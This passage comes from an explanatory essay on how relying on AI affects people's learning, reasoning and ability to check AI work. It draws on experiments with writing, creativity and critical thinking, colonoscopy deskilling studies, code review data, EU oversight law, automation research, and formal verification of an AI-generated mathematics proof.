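| With AI | Practice alone, tested a day later | 0.41 |
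| With AI | Practice with Google Search | 0.46 |
| With AI | Feedback from professional editors | 0.20 |
| Reading an AI-written example | Practice alone | 0.37 |

In the experiment in the last row, some people read a letter that AI had rewritten but could not edit it. They spent about three minutes less than people who practised alone, improved as much as those who used the AI tool, and didn't overrate what they had learned. This is strong evidence against the idea that less effort always means less learning.

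But people who had practised alone wrote no better a day later than people who hadn't practised at all, so the AI had little learning to displace. The advantages in the table also come from an AI model's scores for following the five principles. When human readers used the letters to choose which of two applicants to interview, they picked people who had practised with AI 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone. Readers saw no difference between the AI group and the group with professional editors.

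Readers can also see most of what makes a letter good, such as short sentences and clear headings. Lira and colleagues doubt that a single example would work as well in mathematics or programming, where the final answer often doesn't show how it was reached. The memo falls in between. It shows the manager what a business argument looks like, but leaves out other possible causes and how to choose among them.

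### Ideas first, ChatGPT second

Wong and Qiu (2026) came closer to the case of a half-formed idea in *Think first, ChatGPT later*. They asked 196 university students to improve a product. One group worked alone, another used ChatGPT however they liked, and a third had to come up with their own ideas before working with ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them. Afterwards, everyone had to invent a product without ChatGPT.

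| Group | Creativity on the first task | Creativity on the second task, without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | Lower | Lower |
| Used ChatGPT freely | Highest | Lower, level with those who worked alone |
| Own ideas first, then ChatGPT | Lower | Highest |

The students who used ChatGPT freely lost their advantage once they no longer had the tool, but they did no worse than students who had never had it. In the fraction and school mathematics experiments, by contrast, people who had used AI fell behind. For creative work, *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) warns that AI help may hinder people's later creativity when they work alone. Its two experiments, with 1,100 participants, compared an AI that gave direct answers, an AI that coached people and no AI.

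Wong and Qiu also looked at how students used ChatGPT. Students who could use it freely most often told it to produce the solutions. Those who had to think first more often used it to improve their own ideas. A mediation analysis, which tests whether a difference in behaviour can statistically account for a difference in results, linked this to their later advantage in originality over the students who used it freely. The analysis can't rule out that the students who worked hardest on their ideas were also the most inventive.

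Thinking first can't be the whole explanation, because the students who worked alone also had to come up with their own ideas, and they did worse on the second task. The third group may have learned something from developing their ideas with ChatGPT, or the instructions to improve and evaluate ideas may have helped, with or without ChatGPT. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a fourth group that followed the same steps without ChatGPT. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How human AI interaction becomes more creative* reports research that also points to the instructions, since people and AI became more creative together over repeated rounds only when the people had guidance on developing ideas jointly.

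The result suggests that the manager would benefit from writing down some reasons before opening the chat. But the final task measured creativity, and nobody asked the students to remember or defend their first ideas.

### The same help, earlier or later

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied when people could use a chatbot. They asked 393 people to imagine being on a city council and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. The researchers gave each participant seven documents of uneven reliability and asked for an essay defending the decision. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, with the chatbot available for the first third of that time, the final third, all of it or none. Those with late access or none had to start the reasoning themselves, while those with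 early or full access could ask the chatbot for an answer at once.

The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to the documents. Afterwards, participants summarised as many documents as they could from memory, earning one point for each. One-sidedness is the difference between the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it.

| Chatbot available | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes |
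|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 | 3.79 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 | 3.34 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 | 3.42 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 | 4.41 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes, but worse ones when they had 30. This reversal is statistically clear, though the difference between any two of the 30-minute essay scores could be chance. The most useful comparison is between people who had the chatbot for the first third of the 30 minutes and those who had it for the final third, because both groups had it for equally long. Those who had it first then had 20 minutes to think alone, yet they came up with hardly any more arguments of their own than people who had only 10 minutes in total.

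People who had the chatbot for all 30 minutes recalled about one document fewer than people who never had it. Both groups were about equally good at telling true statements about the documents from false ones, so the loss seems to have been more in recall than in basic comprehension.

Getting the chatbot at the end also helped people write less one-sided essays than those who never had it, though both groups wrote about the same number of arguments. Eight of the people who got it late had at first written only arguments against the offer, then added about two each in favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. They may have weighed those arguments or included them only for balance.

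Starting alone also seems to protect felt ownership. In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who came up with ideas before using AI rated their ownership of the results at 4.99 on average, compared with 3.97 for people who used AI from the beginning. (Kosmyna and colleagues' fourth session also had some people write alone before using ChatGPT, but its contradictory results can't settle the question.)

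### AI that questions or criticises

The form of the help matters as well as the timing. *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, 2026) tested AI as a critic with 1,176 first-year science students at four universities. Three times in one term, students wrote a scientific argument, received feedback and revised it. The AI could point out weaknesses such as missing evidence and unsupported claims but was told not to rewrite the text, so the students wrote both the original arguments and the revisions themselves.

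Ates randomly assigned whole classes to four kinds of feedback. About two weeks after the last assignment, students wrote an argument on a new topic under supervision, without AI.

| Feedback on the draft | Improvement from draft to revision | Later argument without AI (4–16) |
|---|---|---|
| From two classmates | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| From AI | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Own evaluation, then AI | 4.07 | 12.61 |
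| Own evaluation, classmates, then AI | 4.31 | 12.88 |

Students who went straight to the AI's criticism improved their drafts more than students who got feedback from classmates, but did no better on the later argument. Those who first judged their own draft against the marking criteria did better on both, and scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on the later argument than students who went straight to the AI. This is some of the best evidence on how to use AI with an unfinished argument, because students were tested after a delay and had to produce the reasoning themselves.

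The students who evaluated their own drafts before seeing the AI's view also did more work, and Ates acknowledges that the extra time and thought may account for some of their advantage. Self-evaluation did not clearly improve knowledge of the underlying science. Its advantage over direct AI feedback on that measure was 0.17, which could be due to chance.

There is less evidence about AI that asks questions. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared several ways of using AI to come up with ideas in a study of 502 people. According to a summary in *Designing Against Deskilling*, an AI that drew out people's own ideas with questions could preserve the quality of the ideas and people's ownership of them, but people found it more effort. *Critical Inker* (2026) cites an experiment in which people judged logic more accurately when AI framed its explanations as questions instead of stating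 causes. It also cites research in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at spotting it.

Another approach is to show people how they are using the AI, without changing the AI itself. The fraction experiment in *Designing Against Deskilling* tested this with 704 people, most of whom had an assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers only on request. After each problem, some people saw a short note on how much of the work they had handed over and what that meant for their own practice. They asked for the full answer to about one problem in nine, compared with one in six for people without the notes. When they later worked without AI, they solved about 66% of new problems, compared with 60% for people who hadn't seen the notes.

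The evidence for these gains is fairly weak. The researchers had planned one-sided tests, which can detect an effect in only one direction, and neither result would have been significant in an ordinary two-sided test. With the notes, people still didn't do clearly better than those who had practised without AI, who solved 65%. The same was true of the Turkish students whose tutor withheld answers. Giving people points for using less help reduced their use of the assistant, but didn't clearly change their requests for full answers or their later scores.

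### Four steps for an unfinished argument

These results support a procedure the manager could use instead of asking for a finished memo. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence is stronger for some of its parts than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Write the claim and a reason before using AI | Direct for later creativity (Wong and Qiu), with weaker support for essays and recall (Zhi and colleagues) |
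| Ask for objections or gaps, not a rewrite | Direct for later arguments without AI, if people judge their own draft first (Ates) |
| Restate the argument without looking | Indirect, from research on memory and self-explanation |
| Change one premise and predict the effect | None from these AI experiments |

The manager might write a claim and a reason, such as "The £4 delivery fee is costing us repeat orders. I think customers resent paying it when parcels come late, because one complained." This takes a minute or two and gives the model the reason missing from the original one-line request. Like Ates's students, the manager should also note what seems weakest before asking for criticism. Here, the weakest point is probably that the whole argument rests on one phone call.

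The manager could ask the model for objections or gaps: "What is missing from this argument, and what else could explain the fall? Don't rewrite it." A useful reply might be that late parcels could drive customers away even if delivery were free. The manager could then check whether customers whose parcels arrived on time also stopped ordering. If they did, late delivery can't be the whole explanation. The model's objections may be wrong too, so the manager still has to decide which ones matter.

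The manager closes the chat, writes out the revised argument from memory and compares the two versions. Unlike the explanation test with the memo open, this also checks what the manager will be able to recall on Thursday. The generation effect suggests that producing the argument again should also help the manager remember it. Explaining things at length brought no benefit in the Python experiment, which is a reason to keep this step short.

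**Changing one premise and predicting the effect** can test whether someone understands an argument. The colleague's question about charging £4 for returns is a good test because the two explanations lead to different answers. If customers resent paying for bad service, the charge should anger people who received a faulty item much more than people who changed their minds. If the problem is a fee that appears late in the checkout, as the original memo argued, a returns charge should have less effect on first orders, because customers won't encounter it until they send something back. This step follows from what it means to understand an argument, but researchers have yet to test whether practising it with AI-assisted arguments helps people later.

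The procedure takes some of the evening the manager wanted to save. In the 10-minute version of the council task, people who got the chatbot only at the end wrote the weakest essays, so the procedure suits a manager who starts early. A manager with an hour left before the meeting could reasonably ask the model for a draft first, then spend the remaining time on the question about returns.

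## How weaker understanding affects the checking of AI work

A manager who asks AI for a draft an hour before a meeting still has to check it. Larger organisations also rely on people to check AI's work when it writes their software or marks suspicious tissue on a doctor's screen. Checking requires abilities that were often weaker after people had used AI, but few researchers have directly tested how well people check AI's work.

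### Four steps of oversight

Overseeing AI work means knowing what was wanted, noticing errors, judging how much they matter, and correcting or stopping the work. The first cause listed in the memo, a fee that appears only at the end of checkout, shows what each of these tasks requires. It doesn't explain the loss of regular customers well, because they already knew about the fee.

| Step | What the manager has to do | What it depends on |
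|---|---|---|
| Know what was wanted | Remember that the question was about repeat orders, and what prompted the hunch | Memory of the manager's own idea |
| Notice an error | See that a familiar fee wouldn't surprise a regular customer | Being able to explain each link in the argument, and knowing the shop |
| Judge its importance | Work out which recommendations survive without that cause | Being able to say what changes if a premise changes |
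| Correct or stop the work | Find a better explanation, or withdraw the memo | Unaided reasoning to correct it, but only authority and willingness to withdraw it |

People can fail at one step but do well at the others. A manager who has forgotten the complaint about the late parcel could check every line and approve a sound argument for the wrong idea. A manager who notices the faulty cause still has to work out what follows from it. Free delivery above £30 might still make sense if customers are leaving for rival shops, but counting how many shoppers give up at each step of the checkout would reveal little about repeat orders.

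Stopping the work takes the least understanding, since people can refuse to act on a memo they can't follow. But a manager who did that every time would get nothing from the model. Correcting the memo takes the most understanding. A manager who can't correct it may ask the model to, and then has to check the correction.

### What EU law asks of an overseer

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, which covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

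- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency called automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

This rule doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as machinery and lifts.

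Article 14 calls for overseers to understand the system, which is different from understanding the subject. The manager could know that language models sometimes invent plausible causes and still not see that this one is wrong. Knowing about a risk may not protect people from it either. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, telling people that a writing assistant was biased did not stop it from changing their opinions. Article 14 also contains no test of whether a particular overseer can do what it lists.

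### The ironies of automation

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate industrial plants partly because they consider the operators unreliable. They then leave those operators the work that nobody knew how to automate, which is watching for faults and taking over when something goes wrong.

Operators who rarely control the plant lose the skill to do it well. Someone who could once bring a process smoothly to a new setting may now overshoot and have to keep correcting. They may also be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged their own actions. They take over when conditions are unusual, so they need more skill than normal even though theirs has declined.

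People also forget knowledge they rarely use. Bainbridge argues that operators develop a working knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing the results. The first automated plants had operators who had once run them by hand, but later operators would lack that practice. Similarly, a manager who wrote dozens of arguments before using AI may be able to check a memo drafted by AI well, while a new colleague who has always had AI may not.

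Monitoring is also difficult in itself. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task" because the operator can judge only whether the decisions look broadly acceptable.

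The manager's job is easier in some ways than a reactor operator's, because the manager has an hour to reread a page and a half and the operator has seconds to stabilise a reactor. Someone who reviews hundreds of AI outputs, most of them correct, is in a position closer to the operator's. Bainbridge was also reasoning from earlier research on industrial control and did not run a new experiment.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. She also suggests having the computer make decisions at a speed and by methods people can follow, even if this is less efficient. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

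### Doctors and an AI that marks growths

Some of the limited data on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. An AI system can mark suspicious areas on the screen, but the doctor still decides what to do about them.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, the date of a patient's examination determined whether the doctor had its help. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4%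 (145 of 648), a drop of six points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

The fall suggests that the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas alone, but the study was observational. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to centres with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The detection rate is also a share of all patients, and nobody knows how many of them had adenomas, so the rate could have fallen because fewer of the later patients had them, even if the doctors were as good as ever.

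Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that heavier workloads may have left doctors tired or short of time. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall in detection, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths.

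The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. After adjustment, that difference could be due to chance, but if AI helps doctors find more adenomas, we would expect the rate to rise. A change in patients or workload would lower the rates both with and without AI.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

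| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors' gain in the last row almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination, so it is weak evidence that they learned from the AI. Three doctors with below-average detection rates did few examinations in the last phase, which pushed up the group's figure. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall of about five points. AI had not clearly helped them, so they may never have come to rely on it.

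Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish doctors' decline may therefore reflect a lapse in attention that goes away once people no longer expect help. Even a temporary lapse would matter for oversight, since most overseers work alongside AI every day.

Doctors might also be looking less closely because they are attending to something else. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study. A doctor with AI might spend less time scanning each frame and more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. Their suggestions include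 regular practice with the AI off, much like Bainbridge's hands-on period in every shift. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

### Skills that fade unnoticed

Practising with the AI off would also show people how well they work alone. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that experts may otherwise not realise that their skills have declined. A surgeon who stops operating knows that they are out of practice, but one who keeps operating successfully with an AI assistant may take the results as proof that their own judgement is still sharp.

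This is a hypothesis. When Macnamara and colleagues published it, they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. Their best evidence comes from airline pilots who had learned to fly by hand but then spent most of their careers using automation. In a test of manual flying, the pilots were rusty at scanning the instruments and handling the aircraft, but still largely competent. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were, planning the next steps and recognising instrument failures. If the same happens to people who review AI work, they may carry out the steps of a review correctly but miss the errors.

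The evidence that AI users misjudge their own performance is mixed. The Turkish students did not realise that practising with the plain chatbot had left them worse off. But in the better-controlled of Fernandes and colleagues' two studies, people with AI overestimated their scores no more than people without it. Budzyń and colleagues did not ask the doctors to estimate their own detection rates, so we don't know whether the doctors noticed any change.

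### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Software companies have delegated more writing to AI than most other employers have, and they keep detailed records of who checked what. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude, the company's model, in an average of 59% of their work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, because they usually had to check the results or work alongside the model.

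Anthropic staff surveyed about their use of Claude preferred to delegate tasks whose results were easy to verify. But some feared losing the skills to write and criticise code, which they needed to supervise Claude. One security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", and said it took experience to see the problem. The worry is reasonable, since finding errors in code was where programmers who learned a new library with AI fell furthest behind those who learned without it. However, the survey recorded people's fears and did not test their skills. The respondents also worked for the company that sells Claude, and used models that are now more than a year old.

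*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Output per developer had almost doubled by April 2026, when the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

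Each reviewer now handled about twice as many pull requests, and the new ones were larger. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers were covering more changes than people were. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without comment. Some may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but others may have been like Bainbridge's operators, who could fill in a log without taking in the numbers.

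This did not visibly damage the code. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after a change was accepted. This is evidence that lighter human review did not let many more errors through, at least at this company over these months. The automated reviewers may also have caught errors that people missed. But these measures miss errors that nobody found, and a constant share of twice as many changes means about twice as many reversals. Nobody tested how well the human reviewers understood the code they approved.

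In a survey of 239 people for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said that more pull requests needed review since AI-authored ones had become common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, human reviewers now write fewer comments per thousand lines of code than in early 2024. The decline appears in changes both with and without detectable AI use, so it can't be only a reaction to code that reviewers know AI wrote.

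Reviewers also use AI to cope. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand changes or guide their review. This may help them check code they would otherwise have skimmed. But if the AI's explanation contains the same mistake as the code, a reviewer who reads only the explanation will probably miss it.

### Which links researchers have measured

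The argument that completion weakens oversight depends on a chain of claims, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for a task can leave people worse at it alone | Measured, mostly on the same day | Liu and colleagues; Bastani and colleagues |
| Learning with AI makes people worse at finding errors | Measured once, in a small experiment | Shen and Tamkin |
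| Experts who use AI routinely detect less without it | Observed once, not found in a later study | Budzyń and colleagues; Pedersen and colleagues |
| More AI-written work leaves less human attention for each piece | Observed, without random assignment | He and colleagues |
| Experts don't notice their own decline | Hypothesis | Macnamara and colleagues |
| Having a model complete one's ideas makes one worse at checking AI work | Inferred | No direct test |

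The claim in the last row is plausible because explaining an argument takes much of the same reasoning as finding a hidden gap in it. The manager found the missing step about repeat customers by trying to write out how the fee drives them away. People who rarely work out arguments get less practice at this reasoning.

There are also reasons to doubt that weaker understanding makes people worse at checking AI work. Checking can be much easier than producing. For example, a reader who couldn't have written a budget can still notice that its figures don't add up. A manager might also read a model's argument more sceptically than one they had spent an evening on. And reviewing many AI-written arguments is a different kind of practice, which may improve people's checking if they find out which arguments were wrong.

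To test the claim directly, researchers could ask people to bring hunches about their own work, then randomly assign them either to work out the reasons themselves or to have a model do it. After several weeks, everyone would receive new AI-written arguments with planted errors. The researchers could record separately whether people noticed each error, judged its importance correctly and fixed it.

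### How a better model can leave more errors

Even if AI makes fewer mistakes, more of them may get past the people checking it. The number that remain is:

missed errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

As an invented example, suppose a team checks 100 AI outputs a month, 5% of them contain an error, and the team catches 80% of the errors. It misses 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 error a month. Later the team gets a better model with an error rate of 3%, but the team now has 400 outputs a month to check and catches only half of the errors. It misses 400 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 6 errors a month. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

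| | Outputs | Error rate | Detection rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 5% | 80% | 1 |
| More outputs | 400 | 5% | 80% | 4 |
| More outputs, better model | 400 | 3% | 80% | 2.4 |
| More outputs, better model, weaker checking | 400 | 3% | 50% | 6 |

More outputs alone would raise the number of missed errors to four, and the better model would bring it down to 2.4. Weaker checking then more than doubles that number. The rate matters as well as the total, because a team that does four times as much work might accept more errors overall. At first, 1% of outputs contain a missed error. With the better model and the original standard of checking, this would fall to 0.6%, but with weaker checking it rises to 1.5%. The team would have to catch two-thirds of the errors to stay at 1%, and 11 of the 12 to miss only one.

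The calculation does not show that detection rates fall from 80% to 50%, and none of the studies above measured such a fall. If rates did fall, it might be because reviewers had less time for each output, even if they understood the work as well as before. More training would do little about that, but limiting the number of outputs might help.

The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally serious and equally easy to find, and that the team fixes every error it notices. But a better model may mainly stop making the obvious mistakes, leaving ones that are harder to catch even for a reviewer whose skills haven't changed. And if the team misjudged or failed to fix a fifth of the errors it noticed, 7.2 errors would remain instead of six.

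The comparison leaves out the benefits of the extra work, the errors people would have made doing it themselves, and automated checking. A second AI system that caught half of the errors people missed would reduce the six to three, but it would catch fewer if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first. For some work, such as machine-checked proofs, a computer can verify every step, so the detection rate depends much less on the reviewer's understanding.

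## Whether people can oversee reasoning they do not understand

An overseer whose skills have declined can still catch errors if the work is easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 89 and 97 are right takes only one multiplication. If most work were like this, people's poor understanding of what AI produces would matter less.

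### When checking is easier

In one case, mathematics now shows that checking is easier. Multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps by the schoolbook method. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many expected the true value to be 2. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, so multiplying very large matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no method can do much better.

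Checking a finished product takes only about n² steps. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found that the checker can multiply the grids by a random column of numbers and compare the results, instead of redoing the calculation. A wrong answer passes one round at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million. The number of rounds doesn't grow with the size of the grids, so for large enough grids, checking takes less work than multiplying.

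Checking is harder when the mistake is an omission. The manager can quickly confirm that the memo's figures add up. But confirming that it leaves out no important cause requires searching for other causes, which is most of the work of writing the memo.

### Relying on experts and tools

People also rely on work they couldn't check at all. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment needed too much time and too many kinds of expertise for one person. Hardwig argues that an author can still be justified in believing the result if they have good reason to think the others had good reasons for their parts. Someone who insists on working everything out alone will often have worse beliefs than someone who defers to the right people.

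Each part of the physicists' argument can be traced to someone who took the measurements or did the analysis, but the memo's claim about rival shops was a guess by a model that had seen none of the shop's customers. The manager could still reasonably defer to the model, but would need evidence that it is usually right about such claims, for example earlier memos whose predictions came true.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and records what he learns in a notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and so counts as part of his mind. If a language model can play the same role, testing people after taking it away is like testing Otto without his notebook.

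But Otto always has the notebook with him, trusts it automatically and accepted each entry when he wrote it. (Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the last condition is essential.) The manager can't easily consult the model in the meeting, and never worked through the causes it gave before they appeared in the memo. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark is optimistic about thinking with AI, and cites evidence that human Go players made more novel moves after programs surpassed them. He also argues that people will have to get better at judging when to trust such tools.

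The extended-mind view may justify using AI, but it doesn't support the case for human oversight. Having a person check a model is meant to provide a second, independent judgement. If the model is part of how the manager thinks, that judgement is less independent.

### What a proof checker guarantees

OpenAI formalised the 9/4 result in Lean, a proof checker, which is a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. The check has four steps:

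1. Someone writes down the statement to prove, with an exact definition of every term.
2. A person or a model writes the proof in Lean's language.
3. A small core program, the kernel, confirms that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, earlier results or axioms (the starting assumptions). It rejects a proof if any step fails.
4. A separate tool called Comparator confirms that the proof establishes exactly the statement from step 1, using only Lean's three standard axioms.

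Proof checkers apply the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust OpenAI or its model. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of the proof, which runs to 257,771 lines. Two separately written checkers accepted it. The statement being proved is in a file that Maier calls short and readable, so people can read that file and let the computer check the proof.

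Ordinary review is less reliable than formalisation. In October 2026, after a sign error was found, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers that it had not formalised.

### What people still have to judge

Lean can't confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant. The formal statement of the 9/4 theorem covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, and counts each operation as one unit, but it leaves out division, which the theorem in OpenAI's paper allows. A reader has to know whether that matters. It makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems such as the real numbers. But the paper also proves that, for every n from 2 upwards, multiplying two n-by-n grids takes at least n^2.25 ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions, and the Lean proof doesn't cover that.

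A formal statement can also be true but worthless. Part of OpenAI's proof concerns networks that test whether every item in a list is different. Go Check Yourself used this part to prove that any circuit of simple logic gates doing this job must exceed a certain size. The theorem would be trivially true if the definitions accidentally ruled out every circuit that could do the job, so the auditors also built a working circuit in Lean.

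Somebody also has to notice which results matter. According to Go Check Yourself, the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams pointed out in *New Scientist* that this result about lists broke a long-standing barrier in the theory of circuits. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI had noticed. If so, the company published a correct proof without knowing one of the most important things about it. The proof checker couldn't have helped, because it checks a breakthrough the same way as a routine lemma.

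### Why many mathematicians want more than a correct proof

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems. But they argue that a solved problem used to be a sign of new insight, which mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until a student could learn it from a textbook. If companies treat solutions as the goal and produce them faster than people can absorb them, the solutions may stop leading to understanding. The signatories also set students problems mainly to develop their skills, and students don't develop those skills when a model solves the problems for them.

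This is compatible with everything Lean guarantees. A proof can be certainly correct and still teach nobody anything.

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people can't separate answers from understanding, because someone who lacks the understanding usually doesn't know which question to ask. Cohn also warns that checking AI proofs can be miserable work. The proofs are often correct but full of needless complications and long calculations, and reading one carefully may be only somewhat easier than solving the problem.

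In one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues, much as Hardwig might, that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have never fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen sees a formally verified machine proof as one more tool to build on. The analogy is imperfect, because specialists understood the separate parts of that classification when they wrote them, whereas at first nobody may understand any part of an AI proof.

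People can come to understand an AI's reasoning later, though. OpenAI published its faster matrix multiplication method on 2 October, seven weeks before it proved that no method could be faster. By the end of November, Rafael Pass had found an independent proof that the method's speed was achievable, and Shpilka (2026) had explained the method for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Three other researchers had extended the result and shown that this type of argument could never give an exponent below 9/4. Knowing a method's limits is a good sign of understanding it. However, these were experts working on a famous problem, and nobody may be willing to do this work for less famous AI proofs.

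Mathematicians also disagree about how far understanding is the goal. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a range, from people who want understanding so that they can solve problems to people who solve problems so that they can understand. Gowers nonetheless agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve, and gives an example from around the age of 11. While trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Gowers wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those:

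| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of those | 12, 18, 24 |
| Differences again | 6, 6 |

The attempt failed, but when teachers later covered difference sequences, Gowers understood them much better because he had already discovered them. This is one person's memory from half a century ago, but it shows what a student might miss by asking a model for the proof.

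### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians also disagree about who should sign AI-made work. The question has quickly become urgent, as the share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August (Abrishami, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026), OpenAI signs such papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Quanta also reports that the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves credit for humans.

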